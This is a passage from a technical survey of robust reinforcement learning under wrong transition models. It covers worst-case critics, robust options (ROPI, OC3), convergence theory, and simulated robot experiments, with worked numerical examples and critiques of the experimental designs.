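An online version can adjust the weights after every step instead. It uses the robust temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the worst-case target and the current estimate:

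$$\delta=r+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\phi(s')^\top w-\phi(s)^\top w.$$

Suppose the factory's set contains arms of 40, 50 and 60 cm, the current state has an estimated value of 8, and the agent receives a reward of 1. After the same action, the three arms would reach states worth 9, 8 and 6, respectively. With $\gamma=0.9$, the ordinary TD error for the nominal 50 cm arm is $1+7.2-8=0.2$, so an ordinary critic raises its estimate slightly. The robust error uses the lowest value, 6, and is $1+5.4-8=-1.6$, so the robust critic lowers its estimate. At the next step, the 40 cm arm may be the worst. Because the robust critic takes the minimum separately at each step, it scores the policy against an impossible arm that changes length as it moves.

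Finding the minimum requires a simulator that can start all three arms from the same state, and a log from one real machine is not a substitute. If the next state is random and continuous, the sum over $s'$ becomes an integral, which Tamar and colleagues estimate by drawing samples from one reference distribution and reweighting them for each candidate model.

**Does the fit converge?** The 2018 paper says that each round of fitting shrinks the largest error over all states. Tamar and colleagues prove this only for features that average over neighbouring states, such as a grid of non-overlapping tiles. Averaging cannot increase the largest error, so the contraction argument for tables still works. For other features, they prove that the fit shrinks an average squared error in which each state counts in proportion to its visits in the data. That proof relies on the assumption that Li and colleagues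 set out to avoid, which limits how much likelier any model can make a next state:

$$\gamma P(s'\mid s,a)\le\beta\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\quad\text{for some }\beta<1,$$

where $P$ is any model in the set and $\hat P$ is the model that produced the data. (Transitions that end the run are exempt.) When the condition holds, the error of the fitted values is at most $1/(1-\beta)$ times the smallest error that the features allow, or 20 times for $\beta=0.95$.

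Like a KL ball, this condition rules out every alternative to a deterministic simulator. *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (Tamar, Xu and Mannor, 2013) shows that the iteration can diverge when the condition fails at even one state. But the 2014 paper reports no convergence problems in its experiments on trading financial options, even with a set that severely violated the condition, so divergence may be uncommon.

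**The robust gradient.** For the third step, Mankowitz and colleagues show that the gradient of the worst-case return $J$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_s\hat d(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a),$$

where $\theta$ now contains all the policy's parameters, hyperplanes included. $Q(s,a)$ is the worst-case return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat d(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$ under the worst-case model. The policy should thus shift towards actions that are good in the worst case, above all in states to which the worst-case model often leads. The formula has the same form as the ordinary policy gradient, with the worst-case model in place of the nominal one.

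The worst-case model changes as the policy changes. The formula has no term for this change, but none is needed if a single model is worst. That model already minimises the return, so a small shift in it has no first-order effect on the return.

**The compatibility condition.** The agent does not know $Q$ and must approximate it. An arbitrary approximation could bias the gradient, but one kind leaves it exact:

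$$f_w(s,a)=w^\top\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

with $w$ chosen to minimise the squared error $\sum_s\hat d(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,[Q(s,a)-f_w(s,a)]^2$. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero:

$$\sum_s\hat d(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\big[Q(s,a)-f_w(s,a)\big]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)=0.$$

Since $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, replacing $Q$ by $f_w$ in the gradient formula leaves the gradient unchanged. The approximation can still be wrong about individual actions, but its errors cancel in every direction in which the policy can change. The condition is the standard one for policy gradients, except that the states have worst-case weights.

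### What the convergence theorem covers

The theorem in the 2018 paper assumes that the policy has bounded second derivatives, that the critic satisfies the compatibility condition, and that the step sizes shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, as $1/k$ does. Under these assumptions, the gradient of the worst-case return converges to zero.

A policy with zero gradient may be only a local optimum, where every small change makes it worse but a large change would improve it. Mankowitz and colleagues (2016) prove a similar result for ordinary ASAP, which settled on different regions in different runs of a simulated soccer task. By contrast, the greedy policy improvement of Tamar and colleagues, which switches to the action with the highest estimated value, has a bound on its eventual loss relative to the best policy. If every fitted value is within $\delta$ of the correct one, that loss is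 at most $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. This bound is loose, at $180\,\delta$ for $\gamma=0.9$, but ROPI has no such bound.

The theorem also doesn't show that options have any advantage, because it applies to every sufficiently smooth policy, including one with a single option and no hyperplanes. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether options help when the transition model is wrong.

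A more practical problem is that ROPI's gradient formula weights states by visits under the worst-case model, but the algorithm collects its states from the nominal model. The algorithm as listed does not correct for this difference.

Suppose that at the start of a lift the box is either slipping or secure, and that a simple policy cannot tell which. It grips firmly with probability $x$ and gently otherwise. On a slipping box, a firm grip earns 5 and a gentle one 0. On a secure box, a firm grip earns 9 and a gentle one 10. The box slips in 2% of lifts under the nominal model and in up to 30% under the others. The worst-case reward is

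$$0.3\times5x+0.7\times(10-x)=7+0.8x,$$

so the robot should always grip firmly. With nominal weights, the slope is $0.02\times5-0.98\times1=-0.88$, and the updates push the policy towards a gentle grip. ROPI would then end up with the ordinary, non-robust policy and guarantee 7 instead of 7.8, although its critic has the correct worst-case value for each grip on each kind of box.

The conflict disappears if the agent can see whether the box is slipping and a hyperplane separates the two cases. Each option then has its own parameters, so wrong weights can affect where the hyperplane ends up but otherwise only change how fast the agent learns each option. The mismatch therefore does most harm when the policy is too simple, which is also the problem options are meant to solve.

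The theorem also requires the worst-case return to be smooth, and it often isn't. In the three-state example with a fixed, unknown $p$, a memoryless policy that picks action 1 with probability $x$ has a guaranteed return proportional to the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$. The guarantee peaks at $x=\tfrac12$, where the slope jumps from positive to negative because a different model becomes the worst. Gradient steps can approach this policy without the gradient approaching zero.

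Finally, the critic in the theorem differs slightly from the one in the algorithm. The theorem requires the best fit to the true worst-case $Q$ under worst-case visits, whereas robust projected value iteration fits state values under nominal visits. The paper assumes that its function class contains the optimal value function, but this does not guarantee that the class contains the value functions of the intermediate policies. The online version in the paper's experiments with linear features also used a constant step size, which the theorem does not allow.

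### What later work has settled

Later papers have resolved several of these problems for tabular policies, which have a separate probability for every state and action.

Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, handle the kinks with a sub-gradient, a generalised slope that exists even where the ordinary gradient does not. They derive it for any differentiable policy whose slope is bounded. Their uncertainty set lets the adversary choose the agent's next state with probability $R$ at each step. For tabular policies, they prove that following the sub-gradient leads to the best robust policy.

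They also correct the state weights using only samples from the nominal model. Under this set, the worst-case model behaves like the nominal one, except that with probability $R$ it moves the agent to the state with the lowest value. The agent therefore visits states as it would in nominal runs that sometimes restart from that state. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=0.1$, the steps after a restart account for 47% of the total weight in the gradient.

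However, Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022) point out in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* that this set is limited. The threat of a restart lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so the robust problem is equivalent to an ordinary MDP with a smaller discount factor. In this example, $\gamma$ falls from 0.9 to 0.81, which makes the agent more short-sighted. That may not be what a factory with an arm of unknown length needs.

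Their own algorithm handles any set that is rectangular by state. In each round, it first searches for the worst model for the current policy, within a tolerance that shrinks from round to round. It then takes an ordinary gradient step, using the values and state weights from that model. They prove that this converges to the best robust policy when the policy is tabular. The result extends to non-rectangular sets if there is a way to find the worst model, which is the hard part. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) offers a fast approximate search, whose error grows with a measure of how far the set is from rectangular.

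*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) avoids the search for the worst model by deriving a formula for the worst-case state weights. It shows that the worst model differs from the nominal one by a rank-one matrix, so the shift in probability follows the same pattern in every state but varies in size. Estimating the robust gradient from data then has the same time complexity as estimating the ordinary one.

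The proofs of convergence to the best policy rely on gradient dominance, which means that a policy's loss relative to the best policy is at most a constant times the largest improvement predicted from the gradient. If the predicted improvement is zero, the policy must be the best one. In Wang and Zou's theorem the constant is $1/\big((1-\gamma)\mu_{\min}\big)$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the probability that training starts in the least likely starting state. If training starts in each of 1,000 states equally often and $\gamma=0.9$, the constant is 10,000, so the predicted improvement has to fall below 0.0001 before the theorem guarantees a loss below 1.

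An ASAP policy with a few hyperplanes is not tabular, so these guarantees do not apply to it. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats general policies, but it assumes gradient dominance instead of proving it. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for the property, as well as counterexamples and hardness results, so the theory is not fully settled even without options.

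### Limiting the worst runs instead

Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, look for a middle course between ROPI's worst-case training, which they too find over-cautious, and training for the average, which can produce options that fail badly in rare cases. Their method, Option Critic with CVaR Constraint (OC3), minimises the average loss subject to a limit on the worst runs:

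$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E[C]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon(C)\le\zeta.$$

Here $C$ is the discounted sum of costs in one run, and $\mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon(C)$ is its average over the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of runs. The designer chooses the limit $\zeta$ and a probability distribution over models.

This CVaR mixes two sources of bad results: an unfavorable model and bad luck within a run. Suppose one arm in ten is long, long arms drop the box in half of their runs and short arms in 5%, and a drop costs 100. Overall, 9.5% of runs end in a drop, so the average cost of the worst tenth of runs is 95. Almost half of those drops happen with short arms. If CVaR covered only the uncertainty about the model, it would be 50, the expected cost with a long arm. The constraint in OC3 therefore also makes the agent cautious about bad luck that has nothing to do with model uncertainty.

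To handle the constraint, OC3 uses a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable price $\lambda\ge0$:

$$L(\theta,v,\lambda)=\mathbb E[C]+\lambda\Big(v+\frac1\epsilon\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,C-v)\big]-\zeta\Big).$$

For the best choice of $v$, the first two terms in the large brackets equal the CVaR. The algorithm lowers $L$ by changing the policy and $v$, and raises it by changing $\lambda$. While the CVaR is above the limit, $\lambda$ increases, which gives bad runs more weight in the policy update. If no policy can meet the limit, $\lambda$ keeps rising.

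The derivative with respect to $v$ is $\lambda\big(1-\Pr(C\ge v)/\epsilon\big)$, so $v$ settles where a fraction $\epsilon$ of runs cost more. (The printed formula tests whether $\max(0,C-v)\ge0$ instead of whether $C\ge v$. The printed test is always true, and would push $v$ up without end.)

**A running budget.** The penalty depends on the total cost of a run, which the current state alone does not reveal. OC3 therefore adds a number $x$ to the state. It starts at $v$ and changes after each cost $c$ according to

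$$x\leftarrow\frac{x-c}{\gamma}.$$

This is the remaining budget, rescaled at each step to offset the discounting. At the end of the run, the agent incurs an extra cost of $\lambda\max(0,-x)/\epsilon$. With $v=10$, $\gamma=0.9$ and three costs of 4, the budget goes from 10 to 6.67, then 2.96, then $-1.15$. The final overspend, discounted by $0.9^3$, is 0.84, which equals the amount by which the discounted loss of 10.84 exceeds 10. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this overspend adds a discounted penalty of 4.2. Because the policy takes $x$ as an input, the agent can act more cautiously as the budget runs out.

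**Three gradients.** Unlike ASAP, OC3 lets an option run until its termination rule stops it. The agent has a policy $\pi_\Omega$ for choosing an option $\omega$, an internal policy $\pi_\omega$ for each option, and a termination probability $\beta_\omega$. Writing $z=(s,x)$ for the extended state, the gradients of $L$ are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{choice of option:}&\quad \mathbb E\Big[\sum_\omega\nabla\pi_\Omega(\omega\mid z)\,\bar Q(z,\omega)\Big],\\
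\text{internal policy:}&\quad \mathbb E\Big[\sum_a\nabla\pi_\omega(a\mid z)\,\bar Q(z,\omega,a)\Big],\\
\text{termination:}&\quad \mathbb E\Big[\nabla\beta_\omega(z)\,\big(\bar V(z)-\bar Q(z,\omega)\big)\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

The values $\bar Q$ and $\bar V$ are expected losses, penalty included, averaged over the models, and the algorithm moves against these gradients to reduce the loss. The first two gradients make options and actions with low expected loss more likely. In the third, $\bar V(z)$ is the expected loss if the agent chooses a new option, and $\bar Q(z,\omega)$ is the expected loss if it continues with $\omega$. When continuing has the higher expected loss, $\bar V(z)-\bar Q(z,\omega)$ is negative and the option becomes more likely to stop. The paper's theorems establish these formulas but do not show that the algorithm converges.

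To derive the gradients, Hiraoka and colleagues assume that the model parameters are drawn at random, independently in every state and at every step. Under this assumption, training on the distribution of models is equivalent to training on the average transition law, as in the soft-robust algorithm of Derman and colleagues. But a real robot arm's length stays fixed from step to step, and CVaR can be very different when parameters are fixed than when they are redrawn, even if the average loss is the same.

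For example, suppose that nine arms in ten slip on 1% of steps and the tenth slips on 10%. Over 100 steps, a run has 1.9 slips on average, whether it uses one arm throughout or draws a new arm at every step. With one arm throughout, the worst tenth of runs average about 10 slips, because nearly all of them use the bad arm. With a new arm at every step, good and bad draws even out within each run, and the worst tenth average only about 4.6. If the limit for the worst tenth is 5, a policy could meet it in the average model, which in effect draws a new arm at every step, but average about twice the limit in the factory, where each run uses one arm.

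The paper also allows simpler training, with one model drawn per run and used throughout. This reproduces the bad tail that the factory faces. However, the proofs no longer apply, because an option's value then depends on information about the arm from earlier in the run, and $z$ records only the current state and the costs so far.

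## Simulation experiments: robust options

In 2018, Mankowitz and colleagues tested robust options on two small simulated machines, each with one wrong physical parameter.

In CartPole, the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical, up to 200. Acrobot is a two-link arm that hangs from its shoulder and has a motor only at the elbow. The agent must swing the arm up to a target height, and loses 1 at every step until it succeeds or 500 steps have passed.

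| | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Length of the pole | Mass of the link between shoulder and elbow |
| Nominal model | 0.5 m | 1 kg |
| Uncertainty set | Five lengths drawn at random between 0.5 and 5 m | Five masses drawn at random between 1 and 5 kg |
| Test settings | 0.5 to 5 m | 1 to 5.5 kg |

All the agents collected experience in the nominal model. At each step, the robust agents also computed what would have happened under each of the five models in the uncertainty set and learned from the worst case. The researchers then ran each trained policy for 100 episodes at every test setting. This averages out random variation between episodes but not between training runs, and the same method can produce a good policy in one run and a poor one in the next.

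### Two simple options on CartPole

The first experiment used linear features and a deliberately too simple policy, which pushed left or right with fixed probabilities regardless of the pole's state. The policy failed at every pole length, including the 0.5 m on which it had trained, an example of feature-based misspecification. The researchers then used ASAP with a single hyperplane, which gives the agent two options, each as simple as the original policy.

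They expected ordinary, non-robust options to balance poles of about 0.5 m and do poorly on much longer ones. Instead, the options balanced poles of every length up to 5 m, and a search over all the learning parameters did not change this. Options trained against the worst case also balanced poles of many lengths, but they were no improvement on the ordinary ones.

To find out why, the researchers plotted the two regions by the pole's angle and angular speed. The boundary split this plane roughly in half, with one option always pushing right and the other always pushing left. When the pole is longer than expected, a push leads to a slightly different angle and speed, but the new state is usually still on the correct side of the boundary, so the agent picks the right option. The researchers suggest that coarse features may sometimes give robustness without extra work.

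This explanation is plausible, but it probably depends on the task. The agent observes the pole again at every step, and the correct direction to push depends mainly on which way the pole is falling, not on its length. A boundary that suits a short pole therefore suits a long one fairly well. The factory's arm is different because a longer arm needs a different torque in the same pose. An option that applies the same torque throughout a large region would not adjust for this.

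The tests also only made the pole longer than the nominal one, and longer poles fall more slowly. If the cart stands still, a small tilt grows by a factor of 2.7 in about 0.18 seconds for a uniform 0.5 m pole and 0.58 seconds for a 5 m pole, so every test gave the agent more time to react than it had in training. Longer poles aren't easier in every way, since the cart has to travel further to get back under them. Training at 5 m and testing at 0.5 m would be informative.

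The experiment also did not vary how coarse the features were. The value function divided the pole's angle into eight bins and its speed into five, and ignored the cart's position and speed. If this coarseness made the agent robust, the same agent with much finer features and more regions should start dropping the long poles. Without that comparison, the result shows that one coarse agent was robust to one kind of change, but coarseness as the cause is still a hypothesis.

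### Deep networks with one head per task

In the second experiment, a deep Q-network (DQN) had to learn CartPole and Acrobot at the same time. A DQN is a neural network that estimates the value of each action. This one had three hidden layers of 128 units and trained for up to 3,000 episodes. The plain network typically oscillated between the two tasks and solved neither well.

The researchers then gave the network two copies of its last hidden layer, one for each task, and called each copy, or "head", an option. This Option DQN learned both tasks, but its performance fell as the parameters moved away from their nominal values, especially in CartPole. The Robust Options DQN (RO-DQN) has the same heads but trains them towards a worst-case target, like the one used for ROPI's critic.

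RO-DQN solved both tasks across the tested range. The two networks differ only in the target, so this is good evidence that robust training helped.

The experiment is much weaker evidence for options. The task determines which head is active, and that head stays active for the whole episode, so the agent never chooses between options. Within CartPole, RO-DQN is a single policy with no shorter skills. The separate heads stop the two tasks from competing for the same weights, which has little to do with a wrong transition model. Mankowitz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the case for robust options is less clear when there is only one task.

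The missing comparisons are easiest to see in a table.

| Experiment | Policy | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear features, CartPole | One simple policy | Fails at every length | No test |
| Linear features, CartPole | Two options | Works at every length | Works at many lengths |
| Deep network, both tasks | One shared output | Poor on both tasks | No test |
| Deep network, both tasks | One head per task | Gets worse away from the nominal model | Works across the range |

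The first gap hardly matters, because a policy that ignores the state will drop the pole no matter how it is trained. The second matters more, because a robust DQN that learned only CartPole, without options, might have done just as well as RO-DQN. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of options from the benefit of robustness.

The uncertainty set also covered most of the test range. Its five lengths came from the same 0.5 to 5 m range as the test lengths, and only Acrobot masses between 5 and 5.5 kg lay outside the range the designers had allowed for. The results show that an agent can prepare for a known range of lengths, but they provide little evidence of how it handles changes the designers did not anticipate.

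RO-DQN also had more information than the Option DQN. Its training used the outcome of each action under five models, while the Option DQN's used only one. A third agent, trained on the average over the same five models, would have shown whether the worst-case target helped or whether training on other pole lengths was enough.

Ordinary options coped with long poles in the experiment with linear agents but not in the one with deep agents. The experiments also differ in the learning algorithm, the number of tasks and what counts as an option. Any of these could explain the different results, so the two experiments don't show that only deep agents need to be trained for robustness.

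### OC3 on simulated robots

Hiraoka and colleagues added a comparison with average-case training, which the 2018 experiments lacked, and used harder tasks. HalfCheetah and Walker2D are two-dimensional, two-legged robots with six motors each. In HopperIceBlock, a one-legged robot has to get past slippery blocks by jumping over or sliding across them.

The researchers made physical parameters such as torso mass and ground friction uncertain in two ways. In the continuous version, the parameters followed truncated bell-shaped distributions. HalfCheetah's torso mass, for example, averaged 7 and ranged from 1 to 13. In the discrete version, each parameter had a common value with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1. HalfCheetah had three such parameters, so if the draws were independent, about 27% of its runs would have at least one rare value.

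They compared four ways of training, all built on the same option-learning algorithm:

- SoftRobust minimises the average loss over the models.
- WorstCase learns from the worst model at each step, like ROPI.
- EOOpt-0.1 discards all but the worst tenth of its runs and learns from those.
- OC3 minimises the average loss while keeping the average of the worst tenth below a limit.

Each method was trained 36 times, with different random seeds, in each of the six environments. In all six, OC3 had a higher average return over its worst tenth of runs than every other method. It also had a higher average return over all runs than WorstCase and EOOpt-0.1, the two methods that concentrated on bad cases, so doing better than them in bad cases did not require giving up ordinary performance.

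OC3 benefited from the way the researchers set its limit. In each environment, they used the best worst-tenth score that any of the other three methods had achieved. OC3 met the limit in 213 of its 216 training runs, but someone who wanted to use it on a new robot would have to train the other three methods first or guess the limit.

The differences between the learned skills were easiest to see on HopperIceBlock, where friction was usually 2 but occasionally 0.1. The SoftRobust hopper ran with its torso bent far forward, which let it clear the block easily on ordinary ground, but it slipped and fell when friction was low. The OC3 hopper kept its torso upright and moved by waggling its foot. It hopped onto the block and slid across on ordinary ground, but when friction was low it stopped just before the block and stayed there.

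In the rare case, OC3 avoided a fall by giving up on the task, not by finding a way past the block. The owner of an expensive robot may want exactly that, but it achieves less than the word "robust" might suggest.

The options also specialised in ways that a human observer can understand. On HopperIceBlock, the agent used one OC3 option to walk on slippery ground and another to jump onto the block. On HalfCheetah, it used one option to run and another to steady its body, and it used the steadying option mainly when the parameters were unusual. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that an agent might use separate skills for separate dynamics. However, the researchers picked out these examples, and SoftRobust also learned recognisable skills in most environments.

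A further test went beyond the training range by replacing the bell-shaped distributions with uniform ones and widening them by a scale factor. OC3 did better than SoftRobust when the factor was large, which suggests that its cautious policies also helped under some dynamics absent from training. However, the most extreme settings include errors that an engineer is unlikely to make. At a factor of 1.5, HalfCheetah's torso mass would range from $-2$ to 16, and the researchers replaced invalid values with 0.0001, so about one robot in nine would have an almost weightless torso.

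All four methods used options, so the experiment compares training objectives and cannot show what options contribute. Hiraoka and colleagues point out that their framework reduces to an ordinary policy with only one option. Running OC3 with a single option would therefore have been a simple way to fill the gap that the 2018 experiments left.

### Hierarchies under changed physics

Hiraoka and colleagues wrote in 2019 that few researchers had worked on robust options, and still few seem to have trained options against an uncertainty set. More have studied hierarchical policies in general, in which a high-level policy directs low-level skills, and some of these studies include a comparison with a policy that has no hierarchy.

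Li, Florensa and colleagues (2019) introduced HiPPO in *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. In HiPPO, a manager picks one of six skills and follows it for a number of steps that is either fixed at 10 or drawn at random between 5 and 15. The researchers trained a simulated snake and a four-legged "ant" to collect apples and avoid bombs, then changed one physical property at a time without further training. None of the agents was trained for robustness. The table gives the average returns.

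| Robot | Policy | Original physics | Mass changed | Damping changed | Inertia changed | Friction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | No hierarchy | 2.72 | 3.16 | 2.75 | 2.11 | 2.75 |
| Snake | HiPPO, fixed length | 4.38 | 3.28 | 3.27 | 3.03 | 3.27 |
| Snake | HiPPO, random length | 5.11 | 4.09 | 4.03 | 3.21 | 4.03 |
| Ant | No hierarchy | 2.25 | 2.53 | 2.13 | 2.36 | 1.96 |
| Ant | HiPPO, fixed length | 3.84 | 3.31 | 3.37 | 2.88 | 3.07 |
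| Ant | HiPPO, random length | 3.22 | 3.37 | 2.57 | 3.36 | 2.84 |

After every change, both versions of HiPPO earned more than the policy without a hierarchy. But they had also earned more before the change, and they lost more of it. On average over the eight changes, the return fell by 22% with skills of fixed length, by 15% with skills of random length, and by less than 1% without a hierarchy. (The snake's scores for damping and friction are identical for all three policies, so they may be the same result printed twice.)

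A factory would choose HiPPO, because it cares about the return it ends up with. But the hierarchy's advantage comes from being better at the task to begin with, and the changes in physics eroded that advantage. These results don't support the idea that dividing a policy into skills protects it against a wrong model. They do suggest that varying the length of the skills helps, since this reduced the loss in six of the eight cases. An agent trained with interruptions at unpredictable moments may depend less on each skill going exactly as planned.

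A hierarchy could still help indirectly, by making robust training easier. Nachum, Ahn and colleagues tested this in *Multi-Agent Manipulation via Locomotion using Hierarchical Sim2Real* (2019) with domain randomisation, which means training in many simulators with randomly varied parameters and averaging the learning updates. They first trained a low-level policy to walk a four-legged robot to nearby points while the simulator varied the robot's mass, joint friction, motor strength and terrain, and pushed it at random. They then froze this policy and trained a high-level policy to choose a new point every ten steps, adding noise to the chosen points to imitate a robot that does not walk exactly where it should.

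The three tasks were walking around a block, pushing a block to a target, and having two robots push a long block together. The table shows the success rates in simulation, from ten attempts by each of three trained policies.

| Task | Hierarchy, both levels randomised | Hierarchy, only low level randomised | No hierarchy, randomised | No hierarchy, not randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the block | 87% | 77% | 0% | 33% |
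| Push the block | 93% | 90% | 0% | 87% |
| Push together | 80% | 67% | 0% | 87% |

Without a hierarchy, randomisation made the tasks impossible to learn, because the agent had to discover how to walk on varied terrain and how to push a block at the same time. With a hierarchy, it could learn to walk under varied physics first, and the high-level policy could then treat the robot as a point that moves somewhat unreliably. This is the best evidence in this group that skills and robust training work well together, because the comparison includes robust training without a hierarchy.

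Both hierarchies had a randomised low level, so we don't know how a hierarchy without randomisation would have done. Success in simulation mostly measures whether the agent learned the task, so the policy without a hierarchy scored zero because it failed to learn under randomisation, not because it learned something fragile. The randomisation also mixed changes in physics with random shoves and repeated actions, which are forms of noise.

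*From Simple to Complex Skills* (2025) also mixes these problems. It describes a robot hand that turns objects using skills it has already learned. With small errors in its observations, the skilled agent and a baseline both succeeded 85% of the time. With larger errors, the skilled agent still succeeded 80% of the time and the baseline failed completely. This experiment tests robustness to noise in the agent's observations, not to changes such as an object being heavier than expected.

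An agent can also learn several ways of doing a task in a single simulator, then find out after deployment which of them still works. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020) compares this to remembering several paths through a forest, so that you can take another if the shortest is blocked. The designer does not need an uncertainty set, and the agent never trains under altered physics. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) runs a similar test on simulated robots. It changes gravity, friction or the strength of a knee motor, and uses whichever skill in a learned collection performs best, without retraining.

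Like the learning agent in the three-state example, this approach takes advantage of dynamics that stay fixed after deployment. It works only if they stay fixed long enough for the robot to benefit from its trials, if a failed trial does not break the robot, and if at least one of the skills suits the new dynamics.

### Reusing a library of policies

An agent that already knows how the dynamics have changed can calculate which policy to use without the trials. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this that also handles changes in the reward.

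It builds on successor features, which summarise what a policy will encounter in future. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as reaching a goal or taking a step. If the agent has learned how much of each feature a policy will collect, it can value that policy under new rewards just by changing the weights. Nikulski and colleagues add a second set of weights for the transition probabilities. The value of an action is then

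$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i\sum_j p_i\,w_j\,\tau_{ij}(s,a),$$

where the vector $\mathbf w$ of weights $w_j$ describes the new reward, the vector $\mathbf p$ of weights $p_i$ describes the new dynamics, and $\tau_{ij}(s,a)$ is a learned table of predictions for a policy that was best under some earlier reward and dynamics. The agent computes this value for every policy in its library and takes the action with the highest value overall.

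The researchers tested the method in a grid of three rows and four columns, with one blocked square, one exit worth $+1$ and another worth $-1$. The agent moves in the direction it chose with probability $p$ and otherwise slips to one side. Each step has a small penalty. The best route may pass next to the $-1$ exit when slips are rare, but a detour is safer when they are common. The agent trained on the four combinations of $p=0.65$ or $0.95$ with a step penalty of 0.02 or 0.2. They then tested it on 620 combinations that filled in the range between them.

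The table gives the share of states in which each agent chose the best action, and its average error in predicting values, over five training runs.

| Agent | Best action chosen | Error in predicted values |
|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 93.6% | 0.063 |
| Version trained only on changes in dynamics | 91.3% | 0.263 |
| Version trained only on changes in reward | 86.8% | 0.186 |
| Baseline that represents only the reward | 86.7% | 0.131 |

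The baseline trained on the same four combinations as the full method, so its lower score comes from lacking a representation of the dynamics. Its predictions were best when $p$ was slightly below 0.8, the average of the two values it had seen. It had in effect learned a single average of its training worlds, none of which had a $p$ near 0.8. The version that varied only the dynamics predicted values worst of all but chose actions second best, which again shows that an error in the values matters only if it changes which action is chosen.

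The gap between 93.6% and 86.7% is also small in absolute terms. The grid has nine squares where the agent has to make a decision, so if the score counts only those, the difference is about six-tenths of a square. How much this lowers the agent's performance depends on which square it is.

The method optimises average performance over different dynamics and doesn't protect against the worst case, so despite its name it is not robust in the sense of a robust MDP. In the main test, the agent also received the true values of $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf w$, so it did not have to cope with a wrong model. In a further experiment, closer to the factory's problem, the agent estimated these weights from a limited number of steps. It adapted quickly in all the test environments, while the alternatives adapted in only some of them.

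The policies in the library aren't options either, because they have no rules for where they may start or when they should stop. Each is a complete solution to some version of the task. At every step, the agent compares all of them again and takes a single action.

The method comes with a bound on its loss, but the bound is too loose to be of much use here. The formula for $Q$ uses the new dynamics only for the first step and the library's old dynamics after that. The resulting error contributes up to

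$$\frac{2\gamma\,\phi_{\max}\lVert\mathbf w\rVert}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,\max\kappa$$

to the bound, where $\phi_{\max}\lVert\mathbf w\rVert$ limits the size of the reward and $\kappa$ is at least the total difference between the old and new transition probabilities. With $\gamma=0.9$, this term exceeds the largest loss any policy could suffer once $\kappa$ is above about 0.011. In the grid, changing $p$ by a single percentage point already makes $\kappa$ at least 0.02.

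The maximum in this term runs over the whole library because any policy in it might determine the next action. Adding a policy for very different dynamics therefore weakens the guarantee, even though the agent needs a varied library if the dynamics are unknown in advance.

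## Simulation experiments: single policies under changed physics

In most experiments on wrong transition models, researchers train a single policy for one task, without options, and then change the physics. Mankowitz and colleagues do this in their 2019 continuous-control paper, and they also test several rival explanations of their results.

### A worst-case value update

The paper modifies an existing algorithm, Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation (MPO), which alternates between two steps. It first trains a critic, a network $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return after each action. It then samples actions from the current policy $\pi$, weights them by

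$$q(a\mid s)\propto\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\eta\big),$$

and trains the policy network to imitate the weighted actions. The number $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights favour actions with high values.

Robust MPO changes only the critic. The designer supplies a few physical settings, and the critic learns towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\min_i Q(s'_i,a'_i),\qquad a'_i\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s'_i),$$

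where $s'_i$ is the next state under setting $i$. A soft-robust version uses the average in place of the minimum.

The policy becomes cautious because its updates use the robust critic's worst-case values. Suppose that one torque leads to states worth 10, 9 and 4 under three settings, the first of them nominal, and another torque leads to states worth 8, 8 and 7. With $\eta=1$, and ignoring the discount, an ordinary critic compares the nominal values, 10 and 8, so the update multiplies the odds of choosing the first torque over the second by $e^{2}$, or about 7. The robust critic compares the lowest values, 4 and 7, so the update multiplies the odds of choosing the second over the first by $e^{3}$, or about 20.

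Like ROPI's critic, this update needs a simulator that can replay each action under different physics. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) have the agent store the state, the action, the reward and a list of next states at every step, with one next state from the nominal model and one from each alternative. The replay can fail even in simulation. If a walking robot's thigh gets longer while its hip height and joint angles stay the same, its foot may end up below the floor.

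The agent acts only in the nominal model. As with ROPI, it learns what would happen under the other settings one step at a time, but never runs a whole episode in them.

### Nine tasks and a robot hand

The experiments used nine tasks from a standard suite of simulated machines, with three training settings and three test settings per task. The nominal model always used the smallest training value.

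| Task | What varies | Training settings | Test settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Length of first link (m) | 1.0, 1.025, 1.05 | 1.15, 1.2, 1.25 |
| Cartpole, balance | Pole length (m) | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 |
| Cartpole, swing-up | Pole length (m) | 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 |
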